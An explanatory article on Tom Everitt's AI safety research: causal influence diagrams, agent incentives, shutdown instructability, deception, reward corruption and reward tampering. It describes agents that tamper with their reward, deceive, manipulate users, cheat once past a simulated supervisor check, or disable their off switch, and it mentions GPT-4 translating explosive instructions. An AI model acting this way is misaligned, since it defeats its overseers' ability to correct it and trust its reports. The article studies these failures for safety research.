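# Tom Everitt on agent incentives, reward tampering and causal influence diagrams

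## Who is Tom Everitt, and what question has he worked on?

Tom Everitt is an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind. He studies which outcomes an artificial agent has an incentive to bring about, given how its designers build it and what they reward it for. These outcomes can differ from what the designers wanted. A system rewarded for high customer ratings has an incentive to please customers, but it may have an equally strong incentive to rig the ratings. Most of his work is mathematical, and much of it concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the broad range of cognitive tasks that people can.

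Everitt earned two degrees in mathematics at Stockholm University, in 2010 and 2013, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc*, a short biography from his doctoral years. He completed a PhD at the Australian National University in 2018 under Marcus Hutter, a theorist of general intelligence. By June of that year, his papers listed both DeepMind and the university as his affiliations. In late 2020, he and Ryan Carey, of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, founded the Causal Incentives Working Group to apply causal models to AI safety. FHI reported that the group's first papers dealt with agents' incentives, learning systems whose actions a user overrides, games between several agents, and reward tampering. By July 2023, the group also had members at Imperial College, King's College, New York University and Barcelona, according to *Towards Causal Foundations of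 Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023). In mid-2025, Everitt (2025) described himself as an AGI safety researcher at Google DeepMind and the group's leader.

### Rewards and causes in a garden

Reinforcement learning trains a system by adjusting it to obtain more of a numerical reward. For example, a garden sprinkler controller might observe each morning whether it is raining and switch the sprinkler on or leave it off. In the evening it receives a reward equal to a camera's score for how green the lawn looks, minus a penalty for the water used. The controller's policy is the rule that determines its action from what it observes. The policy may be random at first, but training makes the choices that earned more reward more likely, until the controller waters only on dry days. But training responds only to the score, so if the controller could turn the camera towards a neighbour's greener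 lawn, it could learn to do that too.

To reason about such cases Everitt uses causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another where the first directly influences the second. Carey and colleagues use the same garden as their example. Rain influences the sprinkler, because the controller reacts to the weather. Rain and the sprinkler both influence the grass. Every node carries a probability distribution that depends only on the nodes with arrows into it, and the product of these gives the probability of any whole situation:

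P(rain, sprinkler, green) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler | rain) × P(green | rain, sprinkler)

Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. Suppose that it rains on half of all days, and that the sprinkler runs on 90% of dry days and 10% of wet ones. A passer-by who sees it running can infer that the chance of rain is only 10%. If the passer-by turns it on by hand instead, the fact that it is running gives no information about the weather, and the chance of rain stays at 50%. The intervention cuts the arrow from rain to sprinkler in the graph and deletes the middle factor in the formula. Pearl writes this as do(sprinkler = on). Interventions give a workable definition of cause, in which one thing causes another if changing the first from outside would also change the second. Under this definition, the sprinkler affects whether the grass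 is wet but not whether it rains.

Everitt later used causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of this kind that also mark which nodes are an agent's decisions and which are its objectives.

### The universal agent

The Canberra group where Everitt trained worked on AIXI, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents as a mathematical model of a superintelligent agent. AIXI begins by treating every environment that a computer program could generate as a hypothesis about its world. It gives each one a prior weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so each extra bit halves the weight. As observations and rewards come in, AIXI reweights the hypotheses by Bayes' rule, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. No computer can carry this out exactly. In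 his doctoral thesis from the same group, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike defends studying such an agent by pointing to Claude Shannon, who worked out in 1950 how to solve chess in principle, long before machines played it well.

Everitt studied when agents of this kind would rewrite their own goals or corrupt their own reward. He also worked on search and optimisation. *A Topological Approach to Meta-heuristics* (2015) compares the running times of two basic search methods, and *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) examines whether any optimiser can outperform the others if simpler problems are more likely. Two other papers, on an agent's view of its own actions and on its survival, show his method most clearly.

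AIXI is separate from its world, as a chess program is separate from the board. Real agents are part of the world, and other parts of it may contain information about them. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) asked how an agent should choose in this situation. Philosophers offer two main answers. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's own action as evidence about everything connected with it, while causal decision theory treats the action as an intervention and considers only what it causes.

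Evidential and causal agents choose differently in Newcomb's problem. The agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the evidential agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes one. The causal agent takes both because its choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box. If it thinks that box is equally likely to be full or empty, it expects $500,000 from taking one box and $501,000 from taking both. With these sums, the evidential agent takes one box whenever predictions are right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that milder versions of the problem are common, since employers and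 parents predict people all the time and a predictor of an AI might be able to read its source code.

A second case favours the causal agent. A parasite makes people fond of cats, so the urge to pet a kitten is evidence of infection. The evidential agent therefore avoids petting the kitten, even though petting is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, while the causal agent pets it.

The 2015 paper extended decision theory to agents that act repeatedly. Evidential theory then has two versions, because the agent can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. In one example, the agent can pay a doctor to find and remove the parasite before any kitten turns up. An agent that considers only its next action goes to the doctor. One that considers its whole policy notes that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign of health, and skips the appointment. Causal theory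 has only one version, because an agent learns nothing about hidden facts from actions it fixes by intervention. But causal theory has an awkward consequence of its own, which is that an agent following it will pay $300,000 to bind itself to a fine for taking both boxes, if the contract is offered early enough to influence the predictor.

The paper judges a decision theory by how much utility it yields, and by that standard neither theory does best in every case. It also records two limits of causal graphs that matter for Everitt's later work. If an agent plays against an exact copy of its own program, the two choices must agree although neither causes the other, and an ordinary causal graph can't represent that link with an arrow. The causal agent's behaviour can also depend on which uncertainties the modeller assigns to a hidden state of the world and which to chance, and the paper gives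 no general rule for deciding this. Everitt returned to the subject in 2023 with Matt MacDermott and Francesco Belardinelli. The Causal Incentives Working Group describes the result as a clean way to define different decision theories with "mechanised" causal graphs, which add nodes for the rules that govern each variable.

The other question was whether AIXI would value its own survival. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it never receives another observation. They prove that death in this sense has the same value for a reward-maximising agent as a state that gives zero reward for ever.

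If rewards run from 0 to 1, death's reward of zero makes it the worst possible outcome, so an agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it. Subtracting 1 from every reward ordinarily changes nothing, since all options lose the same amount. But death still gives zero reward, which is now the best outcome available, and if rewards are always negative the agent takes the first fatal action it can find. Everitt and his co-authors tentatively suggest using this as a tripwire, so that an agent destroys itself once it becomes competent enough to do so. They add that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

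AIXI has a further problem because it has to learn what its environment is like. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that the world is safe rather than dangerous. Only its own death would be evidence to the contrary, and it cannot learn from that. In the long run, its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it actually follows falls to zero, whatever the true risk. An agent that has never gone near the cliff may still expect the jump to kill it.

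This result may not fully carry over to real systems. Everitt and his coauthors warn that computable agents may behave differently, and a designer can remove the dependence on the reward range by giving death an explicit reward. Still, the example is a good one for Everitt's purposes, because whether the agent guards its existence depends on a choice of numbers that an engineer could easily make without thinking about survival.

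### From universal agents to alignment

In his thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), Everitt argues that reinforcement learning as currently practised is unsafe to scale up to human-level intelligence, but that fairly modest changes could deal with many of the problems. Everitt and Hutter develop this programme in detail in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018). They give two reasons why it is hard to give a machine the right goals. First, human values are specific, and a list that omits one of them can describe a world nobody wants. Second, by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, so a reward that tracks good performance today may stop doing so when a capable agent pursues it.

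They define misalignment as the expected gap between the agent's utility and the designer's, measured on a common scale, over the histories that the agent's policy would produce. Disagreements about situations that never arise therefore don't add to misalignment. They then consider three ways of supplying reward: the designers program the reward function in advance, a person gives rewards as the agent works, or the agent learns the reward function by interacting with people. For each, they draw causal graphs, collect examples of failure and propose remedies. They admit that practical systems are rarely perfect Bayesian reasoners, but argue that intelligent agents have an incentive to come closer to that ideal. This is a reason to expect the results to become more relevant as systems improve, though it doesn't establish that they apply to any neural network now in use. The report won first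 place in the second round of the AI alignment prize, as the Alignment Newsletter noted.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) collected the young field's references in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. The paper covers safety problems and proposed solutions, ways of thinking about AGI before it exists, forecasts of when it would arrive and what would follow, and public policy.

Everitt co-wrote two papers that connect this theory to the way companies now train AI. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed that a system should learn a reward function from interaction with its user and then optimise that function. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), written with Zachary Kenton and others, discussed how mistakes in specifying what a language model should do could lead to deceptive or manipulative text.

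### Why causality?

In 2023, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues began to set out the general argument for Everitt's approach in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They start with agents, which they define as systems that act as if trying to steer the world in some direction. Unlike an asteroid on course for the earth, an agent with the wrong goal might resist being deflected. It might also try to accumulate influence, since influence helps with many goals. They argue that a theory of safety therefore needs a theory of agents that explains how to recognise them, what they have reason to do, and how people lose or keep their own agency around them.

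The concepts in such a theory turn out to be causal. A goal-directed system's goals cause its behaviour. An intention is a reason for acting, and so a cause of the act. Harm, manipulation and deception all concern how someone affected another person's well-being, choices or beliefs. Whether a hiring system is fair depends on how an applicant's gender influences the decision. A counterfactual ("would she have got the job if...") is a question about an intervention. The authors therefore hope that one formal language can describe all of these, and that designers and regulators could use it to tell risky configurations from safe ones.

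This is a persuasive case for causal definitions, but a weaker case that causal models will help anyone with a real system, because somebody first has to find the right graph. The theory also has a central gap, because it can work out what follows from a goal but may have to get its account of what a goal is from elsewhere. When a reader questioned how the post used "intention", a reply on behalf of Everitt and colleagues granted that preferences and goals are very important but may not be inherently causal.

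On a slide in their tutorial, Carey and colleagues raised the practical objection that causal models are hard to learn and that the most advanced AI systems do not seem to need them. They answered with a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Everitt. If an agent adapts well enough to a wide enough range of changes in its environment, one can recover a causal model of that environment from its behaviour. Such an agent must therefore have learned a causal model, even if nobody built one in. In 2025 Everitt narrowed the claim, writing that an agent needs less causal knowledge to generalise to new tasks than to be robust when the environment changes.

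The theorem changed the argument, because the causal model could now be something inside the AI as well as a diagram drawn by the designer. *Theories of Impact for Causality in AI Safety* (2025), a post by Alexis Bellot, a colleague at DeepMind, reflects this change and thanks Everitt and Richens for discussions. Bellot concedes that few convincing arguments for causal research are in circulation, and offers twelve. Some restate the 2023 case, for instance that causal language can give exact definitions of harm, fairness and incentives. Others are about reading the AI's own model. For example, to find out whether a system holds that age should not matter for success at work, researchers would check whether its internal model's forecast for a person changes when only the person's age does. Others are closer to engineering, such as checking an AI's proposed plan against independent data, designing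 better experiments for evaluations, or finding which internal representations drive a model's output.

Most of the twelve are proposals, and Bellot says that causal notions may not fit every property that matters for safety. At least one has since become a theorem that holds under certain conditions. Bellot had asked whether an observer who has watched an AI in some environments could predict its choices in a new one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt call an AI weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can prove that at least one action there would be sub-optimal from the AI's own point of view, and they work out when such a proof exists. This is a modest kind of prediction, because it can rule out an action without identifying which of the remaining ones the AI will take.

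## How can a diagram show what an agent has reason to influence?

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three types of node. Decision nodes (squares) stand for the agent's choices. Utility nodes (diamonds) stand for what its policy should maximise, and no arrows leave them. Structure nodes (circles) stand for everything else. An arrow into a decision node is an information link, meaning the agent knows the value of the variable at the start of the arrow when it decides. Every other arrow means direct causal influence.

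Decision analysts traditionally used such diagrams to help people make better choices. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used them to predict how a machine-learning system will behave once it has learned to maximise an objective. They also gave every node except the decision a function that sets the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and from random outside factors. With these functions, one can ask what would have happened if one part of the world had been different.

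### Four incentive concepts

In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the concepts using the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He has read the weather forecast and knows whether the newspaper has arrived. He wants green grass, which depends on the weather and his watering.

A variable has value of information if the agent could achieve more expected utility by observing it before deciding. The forecast has this value for Mr Jones, but the newspaper's arrival doesn't. A variable has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some outside change to the variable would change the decision. The weather has a response incentive because it changes the forecast, which changes how Mr Jones waters.

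A variable has value of control if the agent could achieve more by determining that variable as well. Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather, but his decision can't influence it. An instrumental control incentive exists only where the agent can influence a variable and thereby change its utility. To define it, imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through the variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the X-only copy makes a difference to expected utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. Formally, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

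E[U(X_d) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

where U(X_d) is the utility the agent would get if X took the value that d would have given it, while everything else followed from the actual decision.

Each concept has a test that uses only the graph. Below, D is the decision, U is the utility, and X ⇢ Y means a path that follows the arrows from X to Y.

| Concept | Test in words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
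| Value of information | Add a link from X to the decision. X must still carry information about the utility, given the decision and the other observations. | X not independent of U, given D and the other observations |
| Response incentive | In the pruned graph, a directed path leads from X to the decision. | X ⇢ D |
| Value of control | In the pruned graph, a directed path leads from X to the utility. | X ⇢ U |
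| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path from the decision to the utility passes through X. | D ⇢ X ⇢ U |

Pruning means deleting the information links that fail the value-of-information test, such as the one from the newspaper. The test applies only to variables that the decision doesn't influence. Information can travel along arrows in either direction, since a forecast is evidence about the weather that caused it. A variable in the middle of a path blocks information if the agent knows it, unless both of the path's arrows point into it. In that case, information passes only if the agent knows that variable or something downstream of it.

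### The recommender and the grade predictor

The paper's main safety example is a system that chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. It observes a model of the user's original opinions. The posts influence the user's later opinions, and both influence clicks. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests without polarising the user to make clicks easier to predict.

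Every node except the decision has value of control here, but the system can't influence the original opinions or the model of them. Besides the clicks themselves, only the later opinions lie on a directed path from decision to utility:

posts shown → influenced opinions → clicks

Suppose that a calm user clicks on 50% of balanced posts and 40% of polarising ones, that a polarised user clicks on 30% and 80%, and that polarising posts polarise the user. The system gets the most clicks by showing polarising posts, which have a click rate of 80%, compared with 50% for balanced posts. If the user saw polarising posts but stayed calm, as they would have with balanced posts, the rate would be only 40%. The difference between 80% and 40% is due entirely to the change in the user's opinions, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on them.

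Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by changing the objective. A separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts how many clicks the posts would get, and the system earns reward for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The posts still influence opinions, but no arrow leads from the influenced opinions to the new utility node. In the example, balanced posts now score 50% and polarising ones 40%, so the system shows balanced posts. It still has reason to find posts the user would like. The method fails if the predictions reflect the effects of earlier posts, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

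In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned the repair into a general method. The designer marks part of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Training then counts only the effects of the agent's actions that do not pass through the delicate part. If a user's opinions are marked as delicate, the trained agent has no incentive to control them, but it may still change them as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence rarely does harm, an assumption that matters a lot when a system reaches the same person every day. They compare something that meets this condition to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust in this way, but say that nobody yet knows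 how to prove it.

The four graphical tests are sound, meaning that if the required path is missing, no choice of functions and probabilities for that graph can produce the incentive. They are also complete, meaning that if the path is present, at least one choice does produce it, so no test using only the graph could rule out more incentives. A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, if polarised users clicked exactly as calm ones do, the original recommender would have the same diagram but no incentive to polarise anyone.

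The tests apply to fairness too. In the paper's other example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school an applicant attends, and the school affects later grades, but gender does not affect grades. The link from gender fails the value-of-information test, so the predictor has no incentive to respond to gender. But the path from race through high school to the prediction remains. If there is a response incentive on race, every optimal predictor will sometimes give a different prediction than it would if the applicant's race were different, even though it never observes race. Withholding the high school removes the incentive but presumably makes the predictions less accurate.

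### Intention and deception

Multi-agent influence diagrams give each agent its own decision and utility nodes, and structural causal games add the functions and probabilities that connect the nodes. Benthall and Lujan (2026) note in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* that PyCID, an open-source Python library, implements some of this work.

Francis Rhys Ward, Everitt and two co-authors used such games in 2023 to define deception. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates their definition, under which one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief about the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe the proposition. In this definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition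 to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false.

In their example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and either defends or retreats. An enemy sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak army. The army gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If the enemy attacks only when it sees a retreat, a weak army gets 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating. So it defends, and the enemy wrongly acts as if the army were strong. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat and get 3 points. Preventing the attack is therefore its reason for defending, and by the definition it deceives the enemy.

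*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024), which Everitt co-wrote, gives an account of intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the money were certain anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, since he would still have burned down the garage if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The paper refines this definition to cover agents who act for several reasons at once and outcomes that sometimes happen by luck. The graphical test for intention, as for an instrumental control incentive, is whether a path runs from the decision through the outcome to the utility.

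Researchers can also test for intention without knowing an agent's goals, by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. This test matches the original definition if the agent always adapts optimally to changes in its environment and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better. Ward and colleagues tried it on GPT-4, a 2023 language model. When a user asked about taking aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. It recommended the aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, which suggests that it gave its first answer in order to get help there. In another case, the test gave a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach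 the user. More likely, the added sentence made the subject of the text more obvious. It is hard to guarantee one outcome in a conversation without changing anything else.

Cutting causal paths can prevent deception, but it can also stop an agent from learning. When Sahbane and colleagues removed the army's influence on the enemy during training, the army learned to be honest. In a second game, where an agent could earn reward only by informing its partner, the same cut left it with nothing to learn.

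### Staying in control of a system

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) applied the diagrams to switching an AI off. AI safety researchers had earlier proposed corrigibility, the idea that a system should accept correction and not try to manipulate or deceive its overseers. Because "try" refers to intentions, which are hard to check, Carey and Everitt defined a variant, shutdown instructability, in terms of behaviour. In their model, the system acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown (H = 0), and the system responds. It then either shuts down, along with any agents it has created (S = 0), or doesn't. The person's resulting utility is U, where 0 is neutral.

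A policy must meet three conditions. It is obedient if the system always shuts down when asked (P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1). It ensures vigilance if the person always requests shutdown when, given what they know, they would expect shutdown to make them better off. It is cautious if shutting down would leave the person no worse than neutral on average (E[U(S = 0)] ≥ 0). Without caution, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

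These conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least 0. A vigilant person requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient system complies. The person therefore does at least as well as if the system always shut down, which caution ensures would give an expected utility of at least 0. The guarantee assumes that vigilance never lapses, and it defines vigilance by what the system will actually do, which the person may find hard to foresee. The conditions also allow some manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

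Shutdown alignment requires only that the system stop when it should, whether or not anyone tells it to. Together with caution, it gives the same guarantee with less supervision. But suppose a chatbot manipulates its user, works out the user's real preference from the resulting instruction, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It is shutdown aligned, because it stops whenever stopping would leave the user better off. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, however, the chatbot would leave them worse off than having no chatbot. It therefore fails a further standard, non-obstruction, which requires that people do at least as well as under shutdown even if they change their minds. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive for every change of mind that leaves the person vigilant.

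None of the three earlier algorithms they examine achieves shutdown instructability without strong assumptions:

- Utility indifference pays the system a compensating reward when someone requests shutdown, so that it gains nothing by preventing the request. At best it ensures obedience to requests that actually arise, and the system may still create other agents that keep running.
- Causal indifference makes the system plan for both a request and no request, while ignoring its own influence on which occurs. This can give full instructability, but only if a system with no stake in the request leaves the person vigilant and remains cautious.
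- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has the system learn and serve the person's preferences. It can achieve shutdown alignment if the system knows those preferences, but the system may ignore instructions if its initial assumptions are wrong.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises reward subject to the three conditions, so it works whenever some policy can satisfy them. But vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility, and a designer who knew that utility could simply maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge the problem and suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits and penalties for irreversible effects. Their definition is more useful for stating the goal than for building an agent that meets it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes their definition as stronger and more nuanced than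 its own definition of not resisting shutdown, and still describes corrigibility as an open problem.

### When people override an agent's actions

A supervisor may also override single actions, for instance to keep a robot from damaging itself. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the agent's response depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best available next action, even if a supervisor would block that next action. The agent therefore learns to behave as if nobody intervened. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of a particular next action instead of the best one. "Virtual" Sarsa uses the action the agent's own policy would choose, so the agent also ignores overrides. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action actually carried out,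 so the agent learns to avoid situations where it expects an override. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that get the most reward, exploit any way around the supervisor that increases reward.

Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small environment where an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before allowing the real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy and aborts, with a penalty of 3, if the agent would cheat in simulation. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real task, tried to cheat, and lost 3 each time. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation and cheated there. The evolution strategy behaved honestly in simulation and cheated in reality. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned the least but were arguably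 the safest, since they exposed the flaw to the supervisor.

Ignoring overrides isn't always good. In another test, the algorithms that left their off switch alone also drank whisky that made their later actions random, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. The convergence proofs cover simple algorithms that store a separate value for every situation and action, so they don't establish how large neural networks behave. For incentive analysis, a diagram has to represent the problem the algorithm actually solves, which may differ from the agent's real situation.

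### Objections

Everitt and colleagues concede that their method requires knowing the causal graph, but argue that many arrows follow from design choices, since designers decide what a system observes and what its reward depends on. This is convincing for the arrows into the decision and utility nodes, but less so for the arrow from posts to opinions, because how posts affect opinions is a fact about people.

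In his thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) asks why so few researchers have put the concepts into practice. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, designers need either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or data on how preferences develop without it. Such data may be expensive. Richens and Everitt's theorem that adaptable agents learn causal models helps only in part, because real systems do not adapt to every change and their knowledge is spread across many weights, where designers can't easily read it. A redesigned system may also perform worse than the unsafe original.

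The graph doesn't show how strong an incentive is either. A recommender that would gain one click in a million by polarising its users has the same diagram as one that would double its clicks by doing so. Everitt and colleagues answer that conclusions drawn from the graph's structure hold even when nobody knows the numbers. That helps rule incentives out, but it doesn't help an engineer decide which of several possible incentives to worry about. Carey adds that the definitions sometimes combine worlds that cannot both occur, such as showing a user one set of posts while giving them the opinions that another set would have produced. Measuring the strength of an incentive from data therefore needs extra assumptions or different definitions.

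In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) calls the approach descriptive because it analyses a given graph, and argues for measuring whether an incentive changes behaviour. In 240 runs with two language models, Su found that incentives described in a prompt had no detectable effect on success. Allocating resources to suit each task raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, but extra computing power can help a model whatever its incentives, so this improvement is weak evidence about the effect of incentives. The null result is a warning that a reward matters only if the system's policy takes account of it.

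Everitt and colleagues also admit that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in the diagrams. Benthall and Lujan extend the framework to repeated decisions and can include how an agent forms its memories, but their model uses the same causal structure at each step. Systems with several learning parts cause a related problem. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe an "actor" that chooses actions to earn a good score from a "critic", which in turn learns to predict the reward. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world and get more reward, although it has no such incentive according to the single-agent test. A missing path therefore reliably rules out an incentive only if nothing else in the system adapts in a way that restores it.

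Carey thinks the framework succeeded in organising safety problems that had seemed unrelated, but only partly succeeded in guiding the design of real systems. He recommends that researchers start from a problem such as control and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing concepts and then looking for applications.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which Everitt co-wrote, uses the diagrams to show a problem with the utility node. The paper asks whether training can make an AI report what it believes about things its developers can't observe. Suppose an engineer trains a system to label computer code as correct or faulty, and every label in training is right. The system may learn either to report whether code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies get full reward in training, and they differ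 only on faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues prove that this risk remains whenever the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside training and the training method doesn't favour some agents that perform optimally in training over others. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent ends up imitating the evaluator. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that inspect the system's internals, but Friedl and colleagues offer no solution. A diagram of the training set-up can therefore have every arrow right and still not show which goal the system will pursue after training.

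## When would an agent tamper with its own reward, and what would stop it?

Suppose a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The robot now gets more reward from standing in the shower than from doing housework. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues used this example to ask whether an agent can learn the intended reward when the observed reward is sometimes wrong.

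They treat several kinds of failure as one problem. A sensor may break, an agent may hijack the channel that delivers its reward, or the designers may choose a poor measure. In one real case, a program playing a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In the paper's model, each state s of the world has a corruption function C_s that converts intended reward into observed reward:

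observed reward in s = C_s(intended reward in s)

Rewards run from 0 to 1. In the shower, C_s gives 1 whatever the intended reward is. In an uncorrupted state it changes nothing.

### Why allowing for errors is not enough

Random noise averages out over repeated visits, but the shower gives the same wrong reading every time. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 for showering and 0.2 for baking cakes. The shower reading may be wrong, or the designers may want the robot to shower and the cake reading is wrong. The robot can't tell which from anything it observes.

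Everitt and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. For any world, they construct a mirror image in which each state's intended reward is 1 minus the original and the corruption reverses the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its intended rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. Regret is how much less intended reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in. If every intended reward and every corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

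The designers therefore have to assume something about the corruption. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are known to be safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They simplify the task further by assuming that the agent can never get trapped, can stay in any state, and has many high-reward states to choose from.

An agent that accounts for possible reward corruption can still fail. It treats the observed reward only as evidence about the intended one and does not seek high readings for their own sake. But even after visiting every state, it may be unable to tell which readings are false. It then settles in the state that looks best given its prior beliefs, and in some worlds that state is corrupt. If there are n risky states and at least two can be corrupt, its average regret per step can reach 1 − 1/n, which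 approaches the maximum of 1 as n grows. An ordinary reward maximiser can do just as badly.

### Better feedback, or less optimisation

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it never gets evidence against the reward it observes in the shower. Decoupled feedback also gives the agent information about the rewards of states it is not in. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should spend its time showering.

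If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can trust what it learns about a state when it can observe that state's reward from a safe state, or from more than 2q states, where a majority vote gives the right answer. For instance, if at most one state is corrupt, at least two of any three observations are correct and agree. When every state meets one of the two conditions, the agent can learn the whole intended reward function in finite expected time, and its average regret falls to zero.

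Everitt and colleagues used this result to compare existing proposals. An agent that learns values from stories can hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere, and a supervisor can evaluate any situation while the agent is safely in the laboratory. Learning by watching a person is less reliable, because the person's actions mostly reveal the value of states they could soon reach. The guarantee suits sensor faults, which depend on where the agent is. It doesn't cover a supervisor who makes the same mistake everywhere, because most of the evaluations would then agree on the wrong answer.

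When richer feedback is unavailable, the agent can optimise less hard. A quantilising agent, an idea that Everitt and colleagues took from Jessica Taylor, visits every state and then chooses at random among those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. With the best threshold, its average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

where N is the number of states. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97. By assumption, at least 3% of states have rewards that high, so the agent has at most about a 1 in 32 chance of choosing a corrupt one. Its regret is then at most about 0.06.

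This bound depends on high rewards being common and on the agent being able to stay in the state it chooses. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version for agents that must keep moving, but it requires estimating the value of every fixed policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

### Rocks, diamonds and a reward function within reach

Also in 2017, Jan Leike, Everitt and others published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments. Each has a hidden measure of whether the agent behaves as intended, separate from the reward the agent sees. They tested two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the problems satisfactorily.

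The Gridworlds code also includes a world of rocks and diamonds, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first released in 2019, use as their running example. An agent pushes objects into a goal area and receives

observed reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers intend a = 1 and b = −1, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user standing in the grid corrects both numbers if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on one of two other tiles to switch a or b between −1 and 1.

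Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function if it inappropriately influences the program that computes the reward or the feedback that trains that program. Here, it could do so by stepping on the tiles or by walking around the user to avoid correction. An agent tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program alone but feeds it misleading information. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

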